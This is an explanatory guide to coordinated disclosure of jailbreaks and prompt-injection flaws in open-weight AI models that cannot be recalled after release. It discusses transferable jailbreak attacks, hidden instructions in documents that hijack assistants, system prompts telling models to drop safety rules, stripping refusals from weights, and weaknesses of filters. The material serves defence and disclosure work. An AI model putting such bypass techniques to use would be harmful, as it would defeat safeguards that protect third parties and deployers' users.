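# Coordinated disclosure for AI models that cannot be fixed after release

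## What an embargo is for, and what changes when copies cannot be recalled

Coordinated disclosure means telling the people who can reduce the harm from a flaw about it before telling the public, on an agreed timetable. Security researchers and software companies developed it for ordinary software, whose makers can write a fix and send it to everyone running the faulty version. Some AI models do not fit this arrangement because their developers publish them as files for anyone to copy and cannot change the copies on other people's computers.

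Suppose a university researcher finds a reliable jailbreak, a kind of request that gets one of these models to give help its developer trained it to refuse. She can repeat the result on a fresh copy on her own machine. People have downloaded the model several hundred thousand times. She writes to the developer, whose engineers confirm the result within the week and start work on a corrected version, but that version won't fix the copies people already have. With ordinary software, she would now keep quiet until the patch was ready. Here it is unclear what she would be waiting for, and she still has to decide whom to tell, how much to tell them and when.

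### Who runs a released model

The file holds the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, often many billions of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it by training it further. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. A closed model stays on its developer's servers and customers send requests to it over the internet, so the developer can change it overnight for everyone at once.

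After an open-weight release, copies of the model run in many places. Inference providers run it on their own machines and sell access. Deployers build it into products for other people, such as customer-service assistants, and either rent access from an inference provider or run the weights themselves. Self-hosters, who may be hospitals, hobbyists or fraudsters, run the downloaded weights on their own hardware. Any of them can add a filter, which is a separate check that blocks or flags certain inputs or outputs. Self-hosters can also leave the filter out without anyone else knowing.

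### How disclosure works for ordinary software

*The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure used for software. It was written at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has passed reports between finders and software makers since 1988. In its account, the process starts when one person learns of a vulnerability, defined as conditions or behaviour that let someone break a system's security policy, whether or not that policy is written down. Everyone who knows about the vulnerability then keeps asking what to do about it, who else needs to know what, and when, until the answers are "nothing" and "nobody".

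They count six phases between those points: discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. The finder sends the maker, or vendor, a private report that lists the exact versions affected, how she found the problem, how to reproduce it, its likely impact and any date by which she plans to publish. Vendors commonly acknowledge a report within 24 to 48 hours. Their analysts then try to reproduce the problem, since reports can be wrong or exaggerated, and prioritize it against their other work. Engineers write and test a patch. If that will take long, the vendor may send out a stopgap, such as instructions for turning off the affected feature.

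The vendor then publishes an advisory, a notice that describes the problem and points users to the patch. Vendor and finder exchange a draft beforehand so that neither is surprised, and they often publish at nearly the same moment. The advisory usually carries an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, so that everyone can tell which bug it concerns. Users then have to install the patch. Householder and colleagues write that the rest of the process is futile if nobody deploys the fix, and that users are far less likely to install a patch that the vendor releases quietly, without explanation. Publication is therefore still needed after the engineers have solved the problem.

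When many companies use the same faulty component, a neutral coordinator such as CERT/CC can pass the report to all of them and manage the timetable. The embargo is the period between the private report and the public advisory, when only those warned know of the flaw.

### Where the 90 days come from

A vendor in no hurry could stretch an embargo for years, so finders set deadlines. The best-known deadline comes from Project Zero, a team that Google set up in 2014 to look for bugs in its own and other companies' software. According to XDA Developers, a technology news site, the team has kept to a 90-day limit since its launch. Under the present rule, given in Google Project Zero (2019), if a fix reaches users within 90 days, the bug report becomes public 30 days after the fix. Otherwise, it becomes public at the 90-day deadline.

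Project Zero relaxed its rule under pressure. In early 2015 it caused a dispute by publishing flaws in Apple and Microsoft products after both companies had missed the deadline. MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reported that the team then added a 14-day grace period for vendors with a patch already scheduled. Willis (2021) later announced the team's 30-day hold on technical details.

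Google defends the deadline by citing how often vendors meet it. Google (2015) counted 154 Project Zero bugs that vendors had fixed, 85% of them within 90 days. Among the 73 that were both filed and fixed after 1 October 2014, the share was 95%. That second figure slightly overstates how often vendors meet the deadline, because a bug filed after 1 October and fixed before the February post can have taken five months at most, so the slowest repairs could not be counted. By the time Willis (2020) reviewed the policy, the share was 97.7%. None of these figures is compared with the share for similar bugs that had no deadline, but the rise over five years suggests that vendors learned to work to the date.

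The length of an embargo is a convention. Householder and colleagues put the normal range at 45 to 90 days and advise both sides to treat a stated limit as the start of a negotiation, whereas Project Zero treats it as a deadline. Either way, the period is a rough allowance for the time needed to write and ship a patch. If nobody is going to patch a model with public weights, a finder who applies a 90-day embargo to it needs some other reason for that length.

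### The bargain, and the part of it that fails

During an embargo, people go on using a product for weeks or months that a few others know to be unsafe, and they lose the chance to switch it off or buy a different one. In return, they get the patch on the day they hear of the danger. Householder and colleagues defend this exchange on the ground that announcing a problem without a remedy can give attackers the advantage until a remedy is available. The standing objection is that attackers may have found the flaw already, in which case the embargo keeps only the defenders ignorant. How worthwhile an embargo is depends on how likely the patch is, how soon it comes and how many people it reaches.

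Householder and colleagues distinguish a vulnerable product, such as a version of Windows with a flaw, from a vulnerable instance of it, such as a particular server running that version. Coordinated disclosure repairs the product, and they leave finding and updating the instances to whoever runs the machines. The developer of an open-weight model can still repair the product by publishing corrected weights, but each existing copy stays unchanged until its holder decides to replace it, and nothing obliges the holder to do so. A company that has fine-tuned the old weights on its own data has some reason to delay, since it would have to repeat that training on the new ones.

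Software has long had a milder version of this problem. Willis (2025) complains of an "upstream patch gap", in which the maker of a component has a fix ready but the companies that use the component in their products have not yet passed it on. Householder and colleagues describe cars, medical devices and industrial controls that someone must visit in person to update, if they can be updated at all, and they worry that such devices could stay insecure for decades. Chip makers have had to disclose flaws that no update could remove from the hardware.

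When a model's weights are public, some people who hold a copy may prefer the flawed version. The owner of an unpatched router is the person an attacker would harm, so he would install the patch if he knew about it and could. A jailbreak usually harms a third party, and a self-hoster who wants the forbidden help has good reason to keep the old version. He can even use an advisory that names the faulty release to choose which one to download. By contrast, if hidden text on a web page can take over an assistant built on the model, the victims are the deployer and its customers, and they will want the corrected weights. A finder weighing an embargo has to ask first whom the flaw hurts, because a corrected version helps much more when the flaw harms the people using the model than when it harms third parties.

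The rest of the bargain is less affected. Inference providers and deployers can quickly add filters to the copies they host. Householder and colleagues note that a cloud service has few separate decision-makers between report and repair, and that it can sometimes patch all its machines within minutes of finishing the code. The developer can warn users against a particular use of the model. CERT/CC caused controversy in 2004 by advising people to use a different browser, but users with several comparable models to choose from can follow such advice fairly easily. The developer can also train its next model differently.

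In security, mitigation means reducing the damage from a flaw that is still in place. Householder and colleagues want vendors to "mitigate what you cannot fix", and regard mitigation as a temporary measure at best. For a copy of the old weights, it may be permanent. An embargo on such a flaw therefore gives people time to build filters, warn users and collect training examples, but it has no natural end. Project Zero's 30-day clock starts when a fix reaches users. With public weights, a fix never reaches every copy, so the finder has to end the embargo on other grounds, knowing that someone else may find the same flaw while she waits.

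### Carrying the practice over to machine learning

CERT/CC staff looked at this problem before large language models were in wide use. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) considered what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers, as software bugs do. They ran this thought experiment first for learning algorithms and then for trained models.

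Spring and colleagues took their algorithm example from a notice that CERT/CC had already issued. It describes a flaw that lets attackers force wrong answers from classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method. The flaw scored 10.0 out of 10 on the usual severity scale. Spring and colleagues doubted that this score was reasonable, because the scale calls for a reasonable worst case, and an algorithm that could be used in almost anything, including a car, has no obvious one. A general-purpose language model presents the same difficulty, since its developer does not know what people have connected it to.

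The trained-model version is closer to the case of the researcher with her jailbreak. Its example was a printed T-shirt that kept two well-known image-recognition models from detecting its wearer as a person. Anyone could download trained copies of both models. Nobody had a list of the products that used them or their descendants, so nobody could notify the vendors. Nobody knew how to train the weakness out either. Spring and colleagues could offer only measures outside the model, such as a dress code for people in view of the camera, or infrared cameras, which an attacker would have to fool with heat instead of ink. They considered whether CVE identifiers would let everyone see exactly which systems were weak but leave them unable to do anything about it. They called this "a bit overly dramatic", since an owner can still decide that a system is not worth the risk.

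Security researchers mostly notify vendors privately before they publish. Researchers who attack machine-learning systems worked under what Spring and colleagues call a "zero notification paradigm": they published, and the people who built or used the system found out with everyone else. Spring and colleagues' firmest prediction, which they thought "almost certain", was that these two practices would clash once a flaw in a widely used product appeared online overnight and got an identifier. They would not guess which side would change. Academics are under heavy pressure to publish fast, and some might stop sharing trained models if an identifier seemed to discredit their work. There were also hopeful signs. OpenAI had released its GPT-2 language model in stages over six months, which Spring and colleagues counted as an attempt at coordinated disclosure, and medical device makers had come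 to accept the practice after uneven progress.

All this was inferred from the customs of two professions, without an actual case in which they conflicted. One later case went the way security people would like. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) cites a Google paper on an attack against ChatGPT. The researchers told OpenAI privately and published only after 90 days. But ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could use the time to change every copy. The case is therefore weak evidence of what the same researchers would do with a flaw in public weights.

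Cattell and colleagues want a disclosure system built for machine learning that uses the term "flaw" instead of "vulnerability". The CVE programme uses "vulnerability" for a weakness that someone can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. That may not cover a hiring model that marks down one group of applicants, although the fault is serious. Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope" of the model's design. Intent is the model's purpose, as stated by the developer. Scope sets the limits of that purpose and lists known problems that the developer does not expect to fix soon. The developer records both in a model card, the document that accompanies a released model.

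The wider word calls for stricter proof, because everyone expects a model to make some mistakes. Their example is a spam filter. A report that it missed one message is nearly worthless, and even thousands of missed messages may call for no more than fresh training data. An easy recipe for getting any message past the filter, however, is a finding. A report under their scheme therefore contains sample inputs, the outputs the model should not have produced, and an argument that these breach the card. The vendor checks that the samples support the claim, then whether the behaviour falls outside intent and scope. If the vendor rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at the vendor's confidential data before ruling. The vendor keeps the samples from accepted reports and reruns them on later versions, since a flaw that is gone from one version can return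 in the next.

Public weights make it easier to check a reported flaw. Cattell and colleagues observe that users of a hosted service often cannot tell which version they are using, and that a flaw is no longer reproducible once the company changes the model. Downloaded weights stay the same, so a provider, a coordinator or a rival laboratory can test the report on the same version the finder used.

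The scheme's weak point is the model card, because a developer who promises little in it has few flaws to answer for. The paper contrasts the extensive card for Meta's Llama 2 with the card for a model that the French company Mistral meant others to adapt, which it calls too sparse for such a process. It proposes a "common use" clause, which brings a use into scope once enough people have adopted it, even if the card didn't cover it. The threshold is left open and could be a share of users or a number of deployments. Either figure would be hard to get for an open-weight model, because people who host the model themselves report to nobody. When the paper was published, the scheme was a proposal with a pilot still to come, and its procedure is designed for a vendor who can fix the flaws the panel upholds.

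### The four policies open to a finder

Householder and colleagues sort a finder's choices by how much she tells and to whom, and with small changes their list serves for models.

Immediate full publication means releasing everything needed to reproduce the flaw, with no private warning or one too short to act on. In software, its supporters argue that users can defend themselves only if they know the full extent of the flaw, that publicity forces vendors to act, and that other researchers can confirm the finding. However, it also gives attackers the same information.

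In coordinated disclosure, the finder usually warns those who can act, waits for an agreed period (the embargo), and then publishes in full or in part.

Partial publication means announcing a flaw and its effects while withholding the details needed to exploit it. It can follow an embargo or replace one. Householder and colleagues see the appeal, since it slows attackers and still lets users protect themselves. But they warn finders against teasing flaws, because in their experience a skilled person can find a weakness after learning only which feature of a product contains it.

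Silence means publishing nothing, whether or not the finder warns anyone privately. Its record is hard to judge because the flaws people kept to themselves are out of view. Householder and colleagues allow silence where disclosure could endanger lives, and would let a finder withhold a report until patches or obsolescence have reduced the number of vulnerable systems. The finder would have to reconsider as soon as there is evidence that attackers know about the flaw. For a released model, patches cannot be counted on, and the decline in vulnerable copies depends mostly on how fast people move to newer models.

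## Finding out who can still act on the flaw

Before the researcher decides how long to keep her jailbreak secret, she needs to know whether anyone could use that time to address it. She can work out most of this without telling anyone what she has found.

### Three steps before writing to anyone

1. Write down who gets hurt when someone uses the flaw. It may be the person running the model, the customers of a product built on it, or an outsider such as the target of a fraud.
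2. Work out whose copy the attacker needs. Someone who wants help with a fraud can ask a model on his own computer. Someone who wants a company's customer records has to reach the copy that the company runs.
3. Look for a point between the attacker and the harm that someone else controls, and put a name to that someone. An inference provider controls the filter on a model it hosts, and a deployer controls what its assistant may open or send. Some of these points have nothing to do with AI. A mail company can catch phishing messages without knowing that a model wrote them.

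In most cases, who can still act on the flaw depends on who runs the copy of the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that anyone who holds the weights can trivially switch a filter off. A filter therefore restrains an attacker only when someone else runs the copy the attacker is using.

One flaw often needs several entries. The researcher's jailbreak would work for a fraudster who runs his own copy of the model and for one who rents access to it, and it might also work on a closed model. She should go through the steps for each of these uses, because there may be someone to warn about one even if there is nobody to warn about the others.

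### Four kinds of flaw

| Kind of flaw | Who suffers | Whose copy the attacker uses | Who can still act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by a person running his own copy | Mostly third parties | His own | Nobody through the model; sometimes those who protect the victim |
| Misuse through a hosted copy | Mostly third parties | An inference provider's | The provider, for its own customers |
| Harm to a deployer's users | The deployer and its customers | The deployer's | The deployer, and in part its inference provider |
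| A flaw that also affects closed models | Any of these people | The closed model's developer's | That developer, for every copy it runs |

When a person misuses his own copy of a model, the developer has no account to close. A developer that runs the model itself can act, as a case in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* shows. Anthropic, which runs its Claude models on a system it oversees, disclosed in September 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It said it had banned and reported accounts engaged in misuse and had used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. If those people had been running downloaded weights, the developer would not have seen the misuse. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) says that the companies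 behind open-weight models "have no idea how they're being used". That is true of downloaded copies, but a developer that also sells access to its model can watch its own customers.

Anyone with the weights can remove the model's refusals, or download a version with the refusals already removed, and so may not need a jailbreak. A jailbreak for an open-weight model therefore matters most on copies that other people run.

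The people who can still act against someone exploiting the flaw are those close to the victim. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A developer cannot change those generators, but the sites where people post the images can take the images down. Such defenders need to know only which kind of abuse is getting easier, and a finder can tell them that without revealing any technique.

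**Misuse through a hosted copy.** The attacker's requests pass through the hosting company's machines, so the company can add a filter or close the attacker's account without waiting for the developer. These measures only affect the company's own customers, and an attacker it turns away may download the weights instead.

A finder has a better case for warning providers about a flaw in a very large model than about one in a model that fits on a laptop. Few people can run the largest models at home, so a larger share of their use probably goes through companies. Smaller models are easier to run privately. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of model versions without refusals, found that 41% of them had between 3 and 8 billion weights, the range that people can most readily run on a laptop or a home graphics card.

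Some providers will not want to help. 10a Labs describes a commercial service that commissioned a version of a Mistral model with its refusals removed and sells access to it alongside mainstream models. Warning that company about a jailbreak would do no good, and it might use the details.

**Harm to a deployer's users.** The attacker needs the deployer's copy of the model, and the deployer wants to stop the attack. Suppose an assistant summarises incoming documents, and one contains text that looks like an order from the assistant's owner to send files elsewhere. The deployer cannot retrain the model within days, but it can remove the assistant's permission to send files or have a person approve each transfer. Neither measure depends on recognising the hostile text.

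Some flaws of this kind need no attacker. CrowdStrike, a security firm, reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security holes when the prompt contained a topic that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers politically sensitive. The test used 30,250 prompts, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers*. The 50% figure is the worst result, so the usual effect was presumably smaller, and counting faults in the output cannot show whether anyone intended them. Whatever the cause, a deployer can keep irrelevant background out of its prompts, check the code before using it, or change models, all without DeepSeek's help.

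Reaching the deployers is the hard part because nobody has a list of them, as with Spring and colleagues' image-recognition models. A finder may conclude that deployers can act on the flaw without being able to name any of them.

**A flaw that also affects closed models.** When a flaw also affects a closed model, the developer can change every copy it runs, so the usual argument for an embargo holds for those copies. The finder may not know that the flaw affects closed models, because she found it in an open-weight model and never tested it on others. The best-known example of such a flaw dates from 2023.

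### The 2023 attack that carried over to closed models

In July of that year, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, reported jailbreaks that they had developed entirely on open models. They sent 388 harmful requests to closed models, with and without the jailbreaks. Without them, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of the requests and GPT-4 with 8.0%. When the researchers tried several jailbreaks on each request and counted a success if any one of them worked, those rates rose to 86.6% and 46.9%. Google's PaLM-2 went from zero to 66.0%, while Anthropic's Claude 2 reached only 2.1%.

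Zou and colleagues suspected that links between the models explained part of this. One of the open models they used had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, and earlier work on image recognition had shown that attacks transfer more easily between a model and another trained on its output. They added that a separate filter in front of Claude may have helped keep its figure low. Either way, a finder should look up which models hers learned from and, where the companies' terms allow it, check whether they have the flaw too.

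They also wrote that they had shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. According to Metz (2023) in the New York Times, the paper came out on a Thursday, and the researchers had told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI earlier that week. Those three companies therefore had a few days' notice at most, while the Google researchers gave OpenAI 90 days in the ChatGPT case.

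Ninety days might not have helped much more. The companies could block the jailbreaks the researchers showed them, but Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, told Metz that there was "no obvious solution" and that anyone with the method could make as many new ones as they liked. The team published some of its jailbreaks and withheld others, but it also released its code. The Center for AI Safety, where two of the researchers worked, wrote in its *AI Safety Newsletter #17* that the companies had taken preliminary measures and that no robust defence was known. A closed developer's power to act "fully" therefore means that it can put whatever repair it has into every copy, though it may not have a good one.

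Meta was in a weaker position than the other three because it had just released the weights of Llama 2, one of the models that failed.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced every closed model in that test, without needing anyone's consent. Llama 2 weights that people kept still behave as they did in July 2023. CBS News reports that jailbreaks are now common and relatively easy. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, played down his own firm's jailbreak of the open-weight model Kimi 2.6 when he spoke to the network.

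Reporting a flaw that many models share is still laborious. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and draws on consultations with 49 experts. It cites the 2023 work as its example of a universal flaw, one that can affect many systems at once. Recipients do not pass reports on by default, so the finder has to write to each affected company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each offer a form that covers only their own systems, and many AI researchers did not know these forms existed. Several had asked Longpre and colleagues where to report a flaw that involved more than one developer, and the answer was usually several places, each with its own form.

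Longpre and colleagues built a form that can send one report to many recipients. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes a centre to which companies would subscribe by subject, so that Meta, for instance, would receive every report tagged with the name of one of its models. Either would reduce the number of separate reports the finder has to send, but a report tagged "Llama" would not reach OpenAI unless somebody had noticed that the flaw also affected OpenAI's models, and the finder is best placed to notice that.

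### How much use lies beyond any provider

Nobody knows what share of an open-weight model's use happens on machines that no provider controls. Researchers have counted machines, modified versions and downloads, but these counts give only partial evidence of that share.

The largest count of machines is *Silent Brothers*, from January 2026. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, produced it with Censys, a company that scans the internet. Over 293 days, the researchers recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 computers in 130 countries running one popular program for self-hosting models. By default, the program answers only the computer it runs on, so the scan picked up only machines whose owners had opened them to the internet. Most machines appeared only intermittently, and 36% appeared only once. About 23,000 of them, or 13%, accounted for nearly 76% of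 the observations.

About a third of the machines were hosted by the largest cloud companies, which can shut down a customer's machine. Another third were on telephone-company and home networks, where often only the owner can. The researchers could not classify the network for up to 19% of the machines, depending on the method.

An attacker can use these machines instead of running their own copy of a model. Anyone can send requests to an open machine without an account, while its owner pays for the electricity. The owner could stop this, and would probably want to if they knew, but someone who finds a flaw has no way to contact them. Over 48% of the machines advertised the ability to run code or operate other software, and 22% could process images, which can carry hidden instructions just as documents can. The machines' owners may be harmed by a flaw as easily as they may misuse it.

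There is less evidence of misuse. The researchers found at least 201 machines with a standard set of instructions telling the model to drop its safety rules. They call this a lower bound because they could read such instructions, known as system prompts, only on machines that exposed them. Reuters, in a report carried by Newsmax, said the researchers could see the system prompts of roughly a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity. That is about 2% of all the models observed.

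I would not lean on the 2% in either direction.

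## Warning inference providers and deployers before the public

Nobody can contact the owners of copies that no provider controls, so the researcher can privately warn only companies she can identify. An early warning is worth sending if the company will use it to do something it could not do as well on the day she publishes. Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

### Whom to tell, and in what order

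The researcher should tell the model's developer first, although the developer cannot change the downloaded copies. Its engineers can check the result and tell her which of their other models they trained in the same way, and they probably know the larger companies that host the model. If the jailbreak also works on a closed model, she should tell that model's developer on the same day. She should tell both developers when she intends to warn others, so that a developer that does not answer cannot delay the other warnings.

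The researcher warns inference providers next, because a filter at one provider covers all of its customers, including deployers she has never heard of. The model's download page often links to companies that serve it, which gives her a starting list.

There are too many deployers to warn one by one. The researcher can write to the few whose products could do the most harm, such as an assistant with access to medical records, and ask the providers to tell the rest later. But if the flaw harms a deployer's own users, as when a model follows instructions hidden in a document, deployers should hear at the same time as providers because they are the ones who can protect against it.

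Sites that distribute weights, such as Hugging Face, cannot recall downloaded copies either. They can post a notice on the download page, where people choosing a model will see it. Because the notice is public, it should go up on the day the flaw is published.

A list of more than a handful of names is hard for one person to manage, so a coordinator such as CERT/CC is then worth involving.

### What the warning should contain

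The recipient needs to know which versions are affected, how to test its own copy, what filter might help, and when the researcher plans to publish.

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and the user's location. Most reporting forms collect only the model's name. For public weights, the researcher should also report the things a host can change, such as whether it runs a compressed copy and what software it uses. These details can alter behaviour, so two companies hosting the same weights may not be equally exposed. For example, the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls it critical to deploy OpenAI's two open-weight models with the message format used in their training for best performance. The researcher should also list the fine-tuned versions she tried and say that she knows nothing about the others.

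The warning should include a test that lets a host find out whether its copy has the flaw without producing anything dangerous. In one of OpenAI's own tests, a system message (the operator's standing instructions to the model) forbids the model to output "access granted" unless a secret condition holds, and the tester tries to get the phrase anyway. The researcher can also use a harmless phrase in place of the forbidden help, provided the model guards it in a similar way. Because models answer differently from one run to the next, she should give the number of attempts and the share that succeeded.

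If the host runs the test, the researcher does not have to attack someone else's live product and risk breaking its terms of use. But a working test usually reveals the technique, so she can describe only the effect in her first message and send the test once a named person at the company has replied and accepted the disclosure date. If she does not fully trust a recipient, she can offer to run the test herself on an account the company provides.

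To help providers filter bad requests or answers, the person reporting the flaw should describe what sets them apart and include a few examples. It also helps to report how many harmless requests her filter blocked when she tried it, since a provider will not switch on a filter that annoys its paying customers.

Coordinators and companies that receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether a flaw is already public or soon will be, because this determines how urgently they treat the report. Of the 12 reporting systems in the comparison, only CERT/CC's and Google's included this question. The coordinators also wanted to know who else had received the report. The researcher can put both facts in the first paragraph of her report.

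Some evidence must not go into the message. If the flaw makes a model produce sexual images of children, even possessing the proof may be a crime. Child-safety organisations advised Longpre and colleagues that finders should send such material only to bodies set up to receive it, such as the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. The developer would get a separate report without prompts or images.

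### What deployers have to add for themselves

A company that buys access to a closed model also gets the developer's filters and account checks. OpenAI says in the gpt-oss card that public weights don't come with these protections, so companies building on the models may need "extra safeguards" to match those around the models OpenAI runs itself.

System messages, which deployers commonly use as a safeguard, are weaker in these models. Developers train models to follow the system message when a user's request conflicts with it. OpenAI found that the gpt-oss models resisted known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini, one of its closed models, but were worse at keeping users from overriding the system message. It warned that a deployer may therefore get less protection from a system message than OpenAI gets in o4-mini. The larger gpt-oss model passed 78% of the "access granted" tests and the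 smaller one 64%, according to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). A deployer that responds to a warning by adding an instruction to its system message should then rerun the researcher's test.

A warned company can also turn off a feature. OpenAI points out that inference providers may let customers attach a standing message to every request, and that a customer could use this message to bypass the model's guardrails if the provider handles it badly. A provider could withdraw the feature, or restrict it to customers it knows, until it has a better remedy. The gpt-oss models also write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI deliberately did not train that reasoning to look safe, and it advises deployers not to show it to users unfiltered. A deployer that has been showing it unfiltered can stop within an hour of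 the warning.

Other measures have bigger drawbacks. Human approval of risky actions becomes impractical when an assistant takes thousands of them a day. A deployer can switch to another model after testing it for the same flaw. It can also fine-tune its own copy to resist the jailbreak, which OpenAI mentions as one advantage of open weights. It can tell its customers so that they can take their own precautions, but the flaw is then hardly secret, so the researcher would want to know beforehand.

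### How good a filter is

Filters are the measure that providers can apply most widely, and some are free to download. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, released in October 2025, check whether a piece of text breaks a written policy. A provider could write a new policy the day a warning arrives and use it without training anything.

In its own test, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for every policy. On this measure, which OpenAI calls multi-policy accuracy, the larger safeguard model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. GPT-5, a much bigger model, scored 43.2% in its reasoning mode, and an internal OpenAI tool scored 52.2%.

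An answer counts as wrong in these figures if any one of its labels is wrong, even if the mistake was to flag something harmless, so the figures do not mean that the filter misses half of all harmful requests. If a model judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, independently of the rest, it would get all five right about 47% of the time (0.86⁵). A provider worried about one jailbreak needs only one policy and would probably see fewer errors.

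OpenAI also tested the filter with a more familiar measure, the F1 score, which is high only if the filter catches most of the items it should flag and most of its flags are correct. The larger safeguard model scored 82.9% on a moderation dataset from 2022 and 79.3% on a public set of chatbot requests, so it is decent at recognising ordinary offensive material. None of these tests measures how well it catches new jailbreaks, and an attacker can keep rewording a request until it passes.

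False alarms are the other difficulty, since nearly all of a provider's traffic is innocent. If 100 of a million daily requests use the jailbreak, a filter that catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag about 10,000 innocent requests. No provider will block that many requests to stop 80. OpenAI limits how much its internal tool has to examine by using smaller, faster classifiers to select the content. In some cases the tool runs only after the user has received the answer, so that OpenAI can step in later if the tool finds a problem.

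The researcher's warning helps by narrowing what the provider has to look for. With a handful of examples, the provider's filter can search for one pattern instead of judging every request against a general policy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. However, OpenAI reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled samples can still outperform its safeguard models. Collecting that many samples would take a provider much longer than writing a policy.

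The value of a warning also depends on whether the provider filters answers, requests or neither. A filter on answers checks for dangerous content however the user elicited it, so it may already stop a jailbreak that the provider has never heard of. Such a provider may run the test, pass it and need nothing more. A provider that filters only requests has more to gain from the warning. One with no filter has the most to gain, but is also the least likely to have anyone reading the warnings it receives.

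### Whether anyone reads the report

In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for vulnerability reporting channels at 264 companies that sell AI products. They took the companies from lists that Gartner, a market-research firm, publishes for corporate buyers, then searched the companies' websites and the main platforms through which companies pay outsiders for finding bugs. Ninety-six companies, or 36%, had no reporting channel. Another 40% paid for reports, 16% accepted them without paying, and 21 companies offered only a contact address.

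Only 8% of model providers had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of companies selling data-science and machine-learning platforms. The researcher can therefore expect to find an address for most developers, but may find none for companies further down the chain. Gartner's lists cover products that large companies buy, and smaller firms may well do worse.

A contact address doesn't help a finder much if the company's policy excludes the kind of flaw she found. Only 18% of the companies mentioned AI problems in their policies. Among the policies that Piao and colleagues could compare on particular flaws, 71% accepted prompt injection, the hijacking of a model through text it reads, but only 27% accepted jailbreaks. Companies seem to prefer reports that look like ordinary security bugs, so a finder whose jailbreak also lets an outsider take over a deployer's assistant should describe the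 takeover first.

Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers, describe the same gap from the finder's side. They say that, among leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic have a definite route for jailbreak reports. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) leave jailbreaks out of their disclosure programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI's safety address a jailbreak that worked across many subjects, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response.

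This testimony comes from people who want the system changed, and they chose the examples. They also give a counterexample, the channel Anthropic opened for reporting cyber jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model after the US government had reportedly had the model suspended over them. Anyone may use the channel without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and may report the same jailbreak to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, since Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks involving weapons of mass destruction is much more closed. A developer with few paying customers to lose would feel less of that pressure.

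In 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute asked developers running disclosure programmes to define the scope clearly, address known weaknesses before launch, and make reports easy to track and reproduce, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They warned that sorting reports could be expensive and that having a programme does not by itself make a model safer. They also left open how to judge the severity of a weakness without knowing where people use the model. This is much harder for public weights, because a developer can use its logs to estimate the harm a jailbreak does on its own service but has no logs from other services that run the model.

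### Sending one report to everybody

The researcher could spend days filling out forms. Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to reduce that work. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether the flaw involves sexual material depicting children. If the third answer is yes, the system stops the submission and directs her to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which fields she sees next. Six fields are compulsory and up to 30 are available.

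At the end she gets a file that other organisations' software can read. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the models she has named, and she chooses which of them receive it. She can also download the file and send it herself. FLARE-AI does not keep a copy by default, which matters because a central store of unfixed flaws would attract thieves, as Longpre and colleagues recognise. Incident databases receive only the public parts of a report, while developers receive the technical details.

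CERT/CC is one possible recipient. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the report arrives in the system CERT/CC already uses for software bugs, and staff review it. If they think it warrants action, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators (companies that build the model into something else). Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the project, said that a finder who spots a problem in one system isn't looking across all the vendors that might share it. CERT/CC can check those other vendors. It can also assign a CVE identifier and publish a notice.

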